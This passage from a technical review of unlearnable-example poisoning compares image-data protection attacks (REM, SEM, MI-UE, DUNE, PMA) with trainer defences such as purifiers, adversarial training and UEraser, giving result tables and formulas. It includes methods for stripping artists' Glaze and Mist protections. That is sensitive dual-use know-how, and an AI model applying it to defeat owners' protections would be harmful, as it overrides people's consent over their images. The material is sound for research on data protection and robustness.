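| D-VAE | None | 88.8% | 83.2% | 90.2% | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| AVATAR | 50,000 images | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| LE | 10,000 images and a pretrained model | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 58.6% | 90.4% |
| BridgePure | 500 pairs | 93.6% | 86.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
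| BridgePure | 4,000 pairs | 93.9% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Against most attacks, all four do much better than JPEG, which reaches at most 85%. LE has trouble with OPS, perhaps because staying close to the poisoned image also preserves the altered pixel. The gaps are larger on CIFAR-100, where clean training gave 74%. D-VAE reached 54% to 63% over nine attacks, AVATAR 61% to 65%, and BridgePure (with 4,000 pairs) 71% to 75%.

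By two standard measures of similarity, BridgePure was also the only purifier that brought the images closer to the originals. The others left them further away than the poison had, in effect replacing a harmful change with a larger but less harmful one.

However, BridgePure's figures are best cases, because Wang and colleagues ran four settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report the best for each attack. The setting matters: adding noise to the protected images before purification helps against TAP but hurts against EM and LSP. The trainer must also train a new bridge for each protection tool. The defence therefore suits someone who knows which tool the owner used, so it is not attack-agnostic.

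The pairs are also useful only if the tool treats the trainer's images the same way as the owner's. LSP draws random centres for its classes, and CUDA derives its filters from a secret key. If every owner had a separate key, a trainer who ran the tool afresh would get pairs with the wrong patterns, and the bridge would probably work much less well. As another precaution, Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services check that users own the images they upload.

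The most worrying result for artists is that BridgePure cleaned paintings protected by Glaze and a similar tool called Mist. With pairs made from only 5 or 10 paintings by one artist, it cleaned 20 protected paintings well enough that an image generator trained on them no longer produced the tools' characteristic artefacts. This evidence is weaker than the classification results because it consists of sample pictures from a single artist's work.

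### Does a clean diffusion model give the game away?

The poisoner of CIFAR-10 wants to keep trainers from learning from its 50,000 training images. AVATAR purifies the poisoned images with a diffusion model trained on clean versions of those same images. A trainer would need the clean images to build this purifier, but anyone who had them would simply train a classifier on them instead. On this view, the experiment shows only that information about the clean images helps to restore them.

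According to Wang and colleagues, the 10,000 additional images used to train LE's purifier are the CIFAR-10 test set. The purifier would then have been trained on the same images later used to measure its success, and the purified training images could carry information about them to the classifier. The final accuracy does not show how much this helped.

The diffusion model has learned from pictures without labels, so the trainer still needs the poisoned set to know which pictures show dogs. This is only a partial answer, because labelling pictures is often cheaper than obtaining them, and an owner who poisons personal photos is usually worried about the pictures themselves.

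Evidence for purification is more convincing when the purifier's model was trained on other images. Wang and colleagues tested this on photographs of 100 people from WebFace, a face recognition dataset. They used DiffPure, which adds and removes noise as AVATAR does. Their diffusion model was trained on CelebA, a separate collection of faces. Accuracy rose from 2% to 87% for EM, from 2% to 78% for LSP and from 3% to 80% for TAP, compared with 88% for clean training. These results are for the best of four noise levels, and some people may appear in both datasets because both contain mostly celebrities. Still, a general face model that anyone can download removed most of the protection in this test.

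Their parallel test on 100 ImageNet classes does not resolve the objection, because the diffusion model it used had been trained on all of ImageNet, including the protected classes.

D-VAE uses no clean data, so comparing it with AVATAR gives a rough estimate of how much AVATAR's clean images contribute, though the two methods also differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, AVATAR was at most 1.2 percentage points better than D-VAE against seven of the nine attacks, and it was worse against four of those seven. It was clearly better only against REM and TAP, by about seven points each. This suggests that a trainer can defeat most of these poisons without any clean images, and that the objection applies mainly to the strongest results on the hardest attacks.

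BridgePure uses a few clean images, none of them from the set it has to purify. With 500 pairs it reached at least 93% against seven of the nine attacks. Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% with a classifier trained on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images alone, so BridgePure must have recovered a great deal from the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found that 500 pairs helped a trainer much more than adding 4,000 clean images to the poisoned set.

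## Changing the training procedure, and the attacks built in reply

A trainer can also leave the poisoned images unchanged and alter how the network learns from them. The usual method is adversarial training, which researchers developed to make networks resist adversarial examples at test time. The trainer needs neither clean images nor knowledge of which attack made the poison, but has to guess how large the perturbations are.

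### Adversarial training and its guarantee

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each collected image $x'_i$. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image close to it:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|r_i\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x'_i + r_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the perturbation the trainer adds, and $\rho$ is the *radius*, the maximum size of that perturbation. For every batch, the trainer freezes the network, perturbs each image with a few PGD steps that raise the loss, and then trains the network on the perturbed images.

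Tao and colleagues showed why this should work against poison. Suppose the poisoner has changed a colour value from 100 to 108, the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. A trainer with the same radius searches all values from 100 to 116, and the clean value is one of them. This is true of every colour value at once, so the clean image $x$ lies inside the region that the trainer searches around $x'$, and its loss can't exceed the highest loss in that region:

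$$\mathcal{L}(F(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|r\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(F(x'+r), y) \qquad \text{whenever } \|x - x'\| \le \rho$$

Averaging both sides over all images gives the theorem that the expected loss on clean data is at most the expected adversarial loss on poisoned data. The trainer can't measure the clean loss but can lower this upper bound on it. The theorem holds for any classifier, any data distribution and any norm.

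The theorem requires the radius to be at least as large as the perturbations, in the same norm, and the labels to be correct. It also concerns expected losses, whereas the trainer has a finite training set and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. The biggest limitation is that the guarantee is weak when the trainer's adversarial loss is high. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 typically still misclassifies about half of the test images under attack, so the theorem alone would guarantee a clean accuracy of only about 50%.

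Measured accuracy is much better than that. These are Tao and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with poison and radius both at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean data | DeepConfuse | Towards another class | HYPO | Random class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| With random noise | 94.3% | 17.1% | 17.3% | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 84.6% |
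| FAT | 87.4% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 87.8% |

With adversarial training, poisoned data gives almost the same accuracy as clean data. Random noise of the same size hardly helps, so the benefit comes from searching for the worst perturbation. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) is a milder variant that stops perturbing an image soon after the network misclassifies it.

In the two-class example with one strong feature and 30,000 weak ones, the best linear rule for a radius of $2\eta$ shrinks each feature's average towards zero by $2\eta$ and uses the result as a weight. It ignores any feature whose average is smaller than $2\eta$ in magnitude. If the poisoner has moved the weak features' averages against the label, to $-\eta$, the rule uses only the strong feature, and accuracy on clean data rises from 16% to $\Phi(1) \approx 84.1\%$. If the poisoner has moved them with the label, to $3\eta$,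 shrinking returns them to their clean value of $\eta$, and accuracy rises from 97.1% to 97.7%.

On clean data, the same rule would reduce accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1%, because it would drop all the weak features, which are useful there.

### What it costs

Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points. The loss is larger on harder data. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, a radius of only 4/255 lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65% on CIFAR-100 and from 81% to 67% on 100 ImageNet classes. Tao and colleagues also warn that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

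Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search makes training roughly eleven times as expensive.

In practice, a trainer can often use a smaller radius than the theorem requires. Tao and colleagues made poison with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and varied the trainer's radius. The best radius was about 0.4 for computed class-wise noise, 0.25 for sample-wise noise and 0.1 for random class-wise noise. TAP is especially fragile. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports that training with a radius of 1/255 on images with TAP noise of 8/255 gives 92.2% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the same training on clean images.

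### Why OPS escapes

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran adversarial training at 8/255 against eleven poisons on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was between 84% and 87% against nine of them. These included AR, although the guarantee does not strictly cover it because its $\ell_2$ budget lets single colour values change by more than 8/255. The other two were OPS and a combination of OPS and EM. Accuracy was 11.8% against OPS, lower than the 15.4% without a defence, and 12.2% against the combination.

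OPS replaces one pixel with an extreme colour. If the pixel was mid-grey, its values change by about 128 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training that searches only 8 steps in each direction can't undo this change, so the pixel keeps nearly the same extreme colour and still indicates the class. A radius of 128/255 would cover the change, but it would also let the search turn the whole picture grey, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

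A trainer who knows where the shortcut is can get around this. Tao and colleagues tested a two-class dataset in which every image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the digit alone predicts the label. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same perturbation limit across the whole image, and it failed. Tao and colleagues instead let the perturbation change the digit freely and kept the photograph fixed. Three networks trained this way correctly classified 89% to 91% of test images with random digits, compared with about 49% for ordinary training. Against OPS, the trainer would first have to find the pixel, which orthogonal projection does.

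### Poison for adversarially trained models

Error-minimising noise makes images easy for an ordinary network, but the trainer's perturbations can make them hard again. REM, the attack in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, therefore minimises the loss that remains after the trainer has perturbed the image:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \max_{\|r_i\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}\big(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+r_i),\, y_i\big)$$

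The poisoner's budget $\epsilon$ has to be larger than $\rho$. Otherwise the inner maximisation can set $r_i = -\delta_i$, which restores the clean image, so the poisoner can never push the loss below its value on clean data. Tao and colleagues make the same argument from the defender's side.

The noise made with this formula failed when the trainer randomly cropped and flipped images, as almost everyone does. With a radius of 2/255, the poisoned model still had 92% accuracy. Averaging the loss over random crops and flips while computing the noise lowered accuracy to between 25% and 31%.

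REM's poisoner must choose $\rho$ in advance, and the results depend heavily on that choice. All the poisons below have a budget of 8/255, and the network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Trainer's radius | Clean data | EM | REM made for 1/255 | REM made for 2/255 | REM made for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
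| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 29.8% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 73.1% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |

A poison designed for a small radius loses nearly all its strength if the trainer uses a larger one, but designing it for a large radius makes it somewhat weaker against ordinary training.

REM is also slow, because each step of its search for the noise includes several searches for the trainer's perturbation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, found that REM took 22 hours on CIFAR-10 and tested which of these searches it needs. When they left the trainer's perturbation out of the surrogate's training, the poison stopped working, and a model trained with a perturbation radius of 4/255 reached 88% accuracy. When they left it out of the noise computation, the attack took six hours and became stronger, reducing accuracy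 to 38%, compared with 47% for full REM.

Their own attack, SEM, replaces the worst-case perturbation with a random one $u$ while computing the noise:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(f'_\theta(t(x+\delta)+u),\, y)\big)\Big), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{U}(-\rho, \rho)$$

Here $t$ is a random crop or flip, and the surrogate still trains adversarially. The change lowered accuracy further, to about 30%, without taking more time. Liu, Xu and colleagues think the noise overfits to worst-case perturbations because they are too similar, while random ones are more varied.

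They describe the loss of protection as slight when the poisoner guesses the wrong radius, but in their results it was large at two of the three wrong radii tested. Against a trainer with a radius of 4/255, accuracy was 32% with SEM made for 4/255, 62% with SEM made for 3/255, 36% for 2/255 and 68% for 1/255. The pattern is irregular, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The choice of network also affects how well the attacks work. A DenseNet-121 trained with a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 reached 81% on REM and 78% on SEM, compared with 83% on clean images. On CIFAR-100 neither attack harmed it. A trainer could therefore defeat either attack by switching architectures, though the model would be slightly worse.

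Poisoning worked better on faces. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on 1,020 photos of ten people. With a radius of 4/255, accuracy was 51% with clean images, 20% with plain EM and 11% with SEM, which is about what guessing would give. The test was very small, with only ten people and 180 test images, but it is closer to the selfies that unlearnable examples were meant to protect.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues proposed a min-max-min attack that arranges the steps differently. The inner minimisation produces the noise, and the outer min-max trains the surrogate adversarially on the noisy images, which simulates the training that the poison must remain effective against.

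### The role of the radius

The main experiments on REM and SEM use a trainer's radius of at most 4/255, half the poison's budget. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and a three-step search, and reached 87.1% accuracy after training on REM-poisoned images. Training on clean images with the same settings gave 87.2%, so REM provided almost no protection. They take this as evidence that the poison is brittle, which seems right, although REM's own derivation already implies that it cannot work at this radius.

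In 2023, Wen and colleagues targeted larger radii with an attack called EntF (entangled features). The poisoner uses an adversarially trained surrogate to move each image's features away from its own class or towards another, so that the classes overlap. Adversarial training can't easily undo this, because the attack damages the robust features it relies on. The attack is consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem, because overlapping classes keep the adversarial loss on the poisoned data high, and the theorem then guarantees little about clean data.

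Zhu, Miao and colleagues compared these attacks and MI-UE, their own attack based on mutual information, at several radii. The figures are again for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with poison of 8/255.

| Training set | Ordinary training | Radius 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| EM | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| REM | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
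| SEM | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| EntF | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

REM and SEM lose most of their effect when the adversarial training radius rises from 4/255 to 6/255. This increase lowers accuracy by about two percentage points when the training data is clean, but raises it by more than 40 points when the data is poisoned with either method. EntF does almost no damage under ordinary training but lowers accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points at every radius in the table, so it protects data only against a trainer who uses adversarial training. MI-UE is the only one of the five that does serious damage both under ordinary training and at every radius, though the trainer still reaches 71% accuracy at 8/255.

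In this table, a trainer who doesn't know the attack would do best with a radius of 8/255, where accuracy never falls below 70%. But the results don't fully agree with other tests. In the same comparison, TAP left 22% accuracy at a radius of 2/255, while *Robust Unlearnable Examples* gives 91% for what looks like the same set-up.

### Stronger augmentation

CutOut, MixUp and CutMix are common augmentations that go beyond crops and flips. CutOut blanks out a square of the image, MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels by area. They give almost no protection against poisoning. In Zhu, Miao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, none of the three raised accuracy above 28% on data poisoned with EM, NTGA, AR, REM, SEM, GUE or MI-UE, while all three gave at least 95% on clean data.

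The likely reason is that the shortcut survives. CutOut removes part of the perturbation, but most attacks spread the perturbation over the whole image. MixUp even preserves the link between perturbation and label. If it blends two poisoned images with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the result contains the perturbation

$$\lambda\,\delta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_2$$

and the label is a mixture of the two classes in exactly those proportions. A network that recognises the perturbations can therefore predict the mixed label without looking at the objects. CutMix does something similar, with each piece carrying its own perturbation and its own share of the label.

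Qin and colleagues' UEraser, from 2023, uses much stronger changes to colour, brightness, contrast and shape, and picks the ones the network finds hardest. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw $K$ random augmentations $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{iK}$ for every image $x'_i$.
2. Compute the current network's loss on each of the $K$ versions.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss.
4. Update the network on the versions kept.

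The objective has the same form as adversarial training, with a choice among augmentations in place of a search within a radius:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{1 \le k \le K} \mathcal{L}\big(F(t_{ik}(x'_i);\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

If an augmented version of an image has a low loss, its shortcut is probably still intact, so training on the version with the highest loss favours those whose shortcut the augmentation has broken. The trainer does not need to know the poison's budget, since a strong colour change can move pixels by far more than 8/255.

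The Lite version draws a single augmentation per image and skips the selection, so it takes little more computation than ordinary training. Max selects the version with the highest loss throughout training. With five draws per image, this takes roughly 2.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, if evaluating the loss takes a third as long as a full training step. The standard version selects only in the early part of training, so its computation falls between the two. Qin and colleagues found that Lite was already highly effective, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the strength of the augmentations.

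Reported results for UEraser vary widely between papers. Zhu, Miao and colleagues got 91% on EM and 93% on AR and NTGA, about the same as the 93% for clean data, but only 70% on REM and 71% on SEM. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, got 82% on EM, 46% on AR, 43% on REM and 39% on SEM. They trained for 80 passes through the data, whereas Zhu, Miao and colleagues normally used 200. The shorter training may explain part of the difference, because networks learn slowly from heavily augmented images. The results also varied between runs on GUE, where three runs that differed only in the random seed gave a mean of 31% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

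In 2025, Gong and colleagues introduced Armor, an attack designed to withstand augmentation. The poisoner simulates the trainer's augmentation while computing the noise and chooses a suitable augmentation for each class. The surrogate has an additional module that relates distant parts of an image, which helps it model the effects of augmentation. Armor extends the step that made REM resistant to crops and flips, and should help most when the trainer's augmentations resemble the simulated ones. UEraser is harder to withstand because it selects the augmentation that most weakens the noise.

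### MI-UE against tailored defences

MI-UE alternates between training a surrogate on the poisoned images and adjusting the noise with PGD. The noise lowers a loss that compares the features of images in the same batch. For image $j$, its main term is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k \neq y_j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k = y_j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\right)$$

where $s_{jk}$ measures how similar the features of images $j$ and $k$ are, and $\tau$ is a constant. Lowering it makes images of the same class look alike to the network and images of different classes look different. A second term, based on distances between features, adds very little. Without it accuracy was 10.1% instead of 10.0%, whereas leaving out the main term raised accuracy to 52%. Making the poison for CIFAR-10 took 3.6 hours, about one and a half times as long as EM.

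Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested it against six defences designed for unlearnable examples. The table includes two of the seven rival attacks for comparison.

| Defence | Clean data | NTGA | SEM | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEraser | 93.3% | 93.4% | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Image shortcut squeezing | 82.7% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.8% | 78.1% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| AVATAR | 89.2% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 86.2% |
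| D-VAE | 93.3% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| LE | 92.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 84.3% |

AVATAR, the best defence against MI-UE, restored accuracy to 86.18%. For each of the other seven attacks, at least one defence restored it to more than 88%. By this measure MI-UE is the strongest of the eight attacks, but it leads SEM by only 2.4 percentage points, and the trainer still gets a useful model.

The measure also assumes that the trainer can pick the best defence for each attack. A trainer who used only AVATAR would get between 85% and 89% against all eight attacks, with the lowest result against NTGA, an attack from 2021. A trainer who used only D-VAE would do worst against MI-UE, but would still reach 85%.

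### Adding a second kind of change

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks keep failing because each makes only one kind of change. Their attack, DUNE, adds two kinds together.

The first, or *spatial*, change is much like targeted TAP, with 30 PGD steps, a budget of 8/255 and the same shift of three classes. The second is a shift in colour. For each class, the poisoner picks three numbers and, in every image of that class, adds one to all the red values, one to all the green values and one to all the blue values.

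The poisoner finds these numbers with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves ten candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. A good candidate makes the surrogate predict the shifted class without changing the image's appearance too much. For both changes, the poisoner averages over five versions of a ResNet-18 saved at different points in its training. The optimisation takes about 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10.

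DUNE's 8/255 limit applies only to the spatial change. Three measures of visual similarity constrain the colour shift, but exceeding their limits only adds a penalty. One limit is a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of a tenth of the colour range, or about 25 steps out of 255. DUNE can therefore change an image much more than REM or SEM can, so adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 may not reach the clean image.

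Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared DUNE with 12 other attacks. These are the results for DUNE, CUDA and SEM with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CUDA had the second-lowest average.

| Defence | SEM | CUDA | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 25.5% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial training | 32.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| UEraser | 39.3% | 40.8% | 19.6% |
| Orthogonal projection | 16.0% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Greyscale | 31.9% | 22.9% | 10.2% |
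| JPEG | 81.6% | 43.3% | 28.9% |
| ECLIPSE, a diffusion purifier | 85.8% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| COIN, designed against CUDA | 24.2% | 72.0% | 19.2% |

No defence in the table gets above 58% accuracy on DUNE. JPEG compression gave at least 79% on every attack except CUDA and DUNE, whose perturbations are not limited to a small norm. The table's adversarial training probably used a small radius, since its 32% accuracy on SEM matches other teams' results at 4/255 and is far below the 86% they found at 8/255.

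An ablation shows that each of the two changes weakens the defence that works better against the other. With the spatial change alone, JPEG restored accuracy to 81% and greyscale to only 19%. With the colour shift alone, greyscale restored it to 71% and JPEG to 47%. With both changes and the five surrogates, accuracy was 12% under greyscale and 31% under JPEG. On 100 ImageNet classes, UEraser was the best defence against DUNE, with 49% accuracy.

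Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested defences adapted to DUNE. Adding random colour shifts and random noise to every image left accuracy below 30% on four networks. Replacing the random noise with adversarial training helped more, but the improvement was still limited. The most successful defence was simpler. It normalises each colour channel of each image and then applies JPEG compression, which raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to 68%.

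Normalising a channel means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the poisoner has added the same number $c$ to every value, the average also rises by $c$, and the shift cancels out:

$$\frac{(x+c) - (\bar{x}+c)}{s} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Only the spatial change should then remain, and JPEG restored 81% against that. The missing 13 points may come from very dark and very bright pixels, where the shift reaches the limit of the colour range and no longer cancels exactly. Adversarial training restored 79% against the spatial change alone, so a trainer who suspects DUNE could next test combining it with normalisation.

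## Whether the poison holds in a real web scrape

Most experiments so far favour the poisoner because every training image is poisoned, the network starts from random parameters, and the poisoner and the trainer use the same classes for the same task. But people who train on web scrapes mix many sources, often start from a model pretrained on a large image collection, and may want something other than a classifier.

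### When only some images carry poison

All 12 million pictures copied from Cara would make up 1.2% of a scrape of a billion images. Published tests rarely use poisoning rates near that low. In *APBench*, a shared benchmark of attacks and defences, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) poisoned 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of CIFAR-10 with EM, REM, LSP and AR. Their graphs, which give no exact figures, show that a ResNet-18 trained without a defence kept roughly 70% accuracy or more at every rate, compared with 12% to 21% on fully poisoned sets. They conclude that the attacks have little effect when the poisoning rate is small.

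Even a very small share of clean images raises accuracy a lot. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tests AUE, a strengthened form of error-minimising noise, and AAP, a strengthened form of adversarial poison. With 95% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, leaving 2,500 clean images, accuracy was 76% for AUE and 82% to 84% for two versions of AAP.

The high accuracy in these results might come entirely from the clean images, so it does not by itself show that the poison failed. To find out, a researcher has to train a second model on the clean images alone. If it does as well as the model trained on everything, the poisoned images did not improve accuracy, and the poison protected their owner.

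Huang and colleagues made this comparison with EM on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the whole set without poison reached 94.95%.

| Poisoning rate | Clean share alone | With sample-wise EM images added | With class-wise EM images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |

They describe the two kinds of model as performing similarly and conclude that the noise still works. This is mostly right, though the poisoned images helped a little in every case. A useful way to judge the gain is to divide it by what the same images would have added without poison:

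$$\frac{A_{\text{mixed}} - A_{\text{clean share}}}{A_{\text{all clean}} - A_{\text{clean share}}}$$

$A$ is test accuracy. The ratio is 0 if the poisoned images are useless to the trainer and 1 if the poison has no effect. At a poisoning rate of 80%, it is 2.55/10.65, or about 0.24, for sample-wise noise and 0.28 for class-wise noise. EM therefore removed about three quarters of the accuracy gain that the images would have given if clean. At 20%, the denominator is only 1.2 percentage points, so small random differences between training runs could change the ratio a lot.

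Networks seem to learn more from images with adversarial poison. With 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 88% for AUE, 90% for targeted AAP and 91% for untargeted AAP. If the clean fifth alone would have given about 84%, as it did for Huang and colleagues, the AAP images added at least half as much accuracy as clean ones would have. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn useful features from TAP. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models separately.

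*Beyond Full Poisoning* tested REM with a large budget of 25/255. Accuracy was 21.8% with every image poisoned, but 93.8% with 80% poisoned. That is almost the same as the 94.1% from clean training, and about nine points above what training on only the clean fifth of the images normally gives. If other teams can reproduce this, a poison can look excellent when every image is poisoned and still protect almost nothing when 80% are.

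The two-feature example from earlier helps explain why a clean minority is enough. The poison there moved the useless feature $x_2$ from an average of 0 to 1.74 or −1.74, depending on the class. A network that sees both kinds of image can learn to follow $x_2$ when it is beyond 0.87 in either direction and to use the real feature $x_1$ otherwise. Clean images go beyond 0.87 only 8% of the time, so the accuracy of this rule on clean data is about

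$$0.92 \times 69.1\% + 0.08 \times 50\% \approx 67.6\%$$

This is close to the 69.1% for a rule trained on clean data. From the clean images, the model learns to classify without the shortcut, which is also absent at test time.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the owner wants. EM mostly works for an illustrator who only wants her pictures to contribute nothing to the scraper's model. It won't help her ruin the model, because the other images can dilute the poison.

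### When one person owns a whole class

Random mixing is a hard case for the owner because every class keeps some clean images. In face recognition, however, each person is a class, so someone who protects all their photos poisons the entire class.

Huang and colleagues tested this on WebFace with 50 protected people among 10,525 unprotected ones. They made the noise with photos of 100 other people from CelebA. The trained model recognised clean photos of the protected people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The protected people made up less than half a percent of the identities, so the poison can work even when the overall poisoning rate is low.

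The noise also worked when moved to another dataset. Huang and colleagues generated it for the ship class of CIFAR-10 and added the poisoned ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. A model trained on the combined data at first recognised up to 60% of clean ships, but had lost this ability by the end of training.

This arrangement can fail because other people also post photos. If a friend uploads unprotected pictures and the trainer labels them with the right name, the class again contains clean images. The results for random mixing suggest that a modest number of such pictures could undo much of the protection, though the WebFace experiment did not test this.

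### A poison designed for mixed data

*Beyond Full Poisoning* also proposes the parameter matching attack (PMA) for partly poisoned sets. The usual poisoning objective conflicts with training on these sets, because the trainer lowers the loss on their clean images while the poisoner tries to raise the loss on other clean images from the same source.

PMA avoids asking for a high loss directly. The poisoner trains a deliberately bad model, called the destination model, on clean images from elsewhere plus the images to protect, with random wrong labels on the latter. A second surrogate trains on the same mixture, but with perturbations and correct labels. The poisoner adjusts the perturbations so that each training step takes the second model closer to the bad one, as measured by

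$$d = \frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

Here $\theta^{\text{des}}$ contains the destination model's parameters and $\theta$ those of the second model. Dividing by the size of the destination model's latest step keeps the measure useful late in training, when parameters change very little.

The table gives PMA's results on CIFAR-10 when the poisoner doesn't know which clean images the trainer has. The last column repeats Huang and colleagues' figures for the clean share alone.

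| Poisoning rate | PMA, 8/255 | PMA, 16/255 | PMA, 25/255 | Clean share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 78.0% | 60.2% | 84.3% |

At 25/255 and poisoning rates of 40% or more, PMA lowers accuracy by 20 to 26 points compared with training on the clean images alone. But this budget lets every colour value change by a tenth of its range, three times the usual limit. At 8/255 and a rate of 80%, adding the poisoned images appears to have raised accuracy by more than six points, so PMA protected them less well than EM did.

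*Beyond Full Poisoning* presents a 40% poisoning rate as realistic, on the grounds that a trainer who could collect enough clean data to lower the rate would not need the owner's images. This may hold for a large, specialised dataset, but an owner whose pictures are a tiny part of a general scrape can't reach 40%.

A trainer who keeps track of where images came from can train one model on each source, test it on clean images and drop any source that gives very low accuracy. This detected PMA's poisoned source every time. After several extra training runs, the trainer gets the accuracy of the clean share, and the owner's images go unused.

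### Starting from a pretrained model

Trainers often start with a network already trained on another collection and *fine-tune* it, which means continuing the training on their own images. Such a network already has features that help it recognise fur, wheels and wings, so the poison's shortcut has to compete with them.

*When Priors Backfire* measures how much this helps. It fine-tunes all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on clean images gave 84.10% accuracy. The table compares the model's accuracy after fine-tuning on poisoned images with that of a ResNet-18 trained on them from random parameters. TUE is an attack meant to work on training with or without labels, and BAIT is the paper's own attack.

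| Poison | Random start | ImageNet-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| *One for All* | 41.34% | 65.70% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

TUE was one of the strongest poisons against randomly initialised models, but it lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, EM lowered the pretrained model's accuracy even less, from 55.73% with clean images to 55.53%.

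The poison's effect depends on what the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy on poisoned data fell gradually as pretrained layers were replaced one by one with random ones. The pretraining data also mattered. For EM-poisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy was 28% after pretraining on SVHN's house numbers and 49% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, because features learned from digits help little in recognising animals and vehicles.

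The clean figure of 84.10% is surprisingly low, since a ResNet-18 trained from scratch usually reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet networks are designed for much larger images, and their first layers shrink a 32 by 32 image quickly, which may explain the gap. A trainer who suspected EM would do better with a purifier such as D-VAE, which restored accuracy to 89%. But fine-tuning a pretrained model is routine, so a trainer may weaken the poison without suspecting it.

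Giving the poisoner a pretrained surrogate does not solve the problem. Models trained on data poisoned this way still reached 60% accuracy with EM noise and 56% with REM noise.

### BAIT and the channel-level attack

BAIT stands for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets". It uses one perturbation per class and tries to make each strong enough to overrule what a pretrained network sees in the picture:

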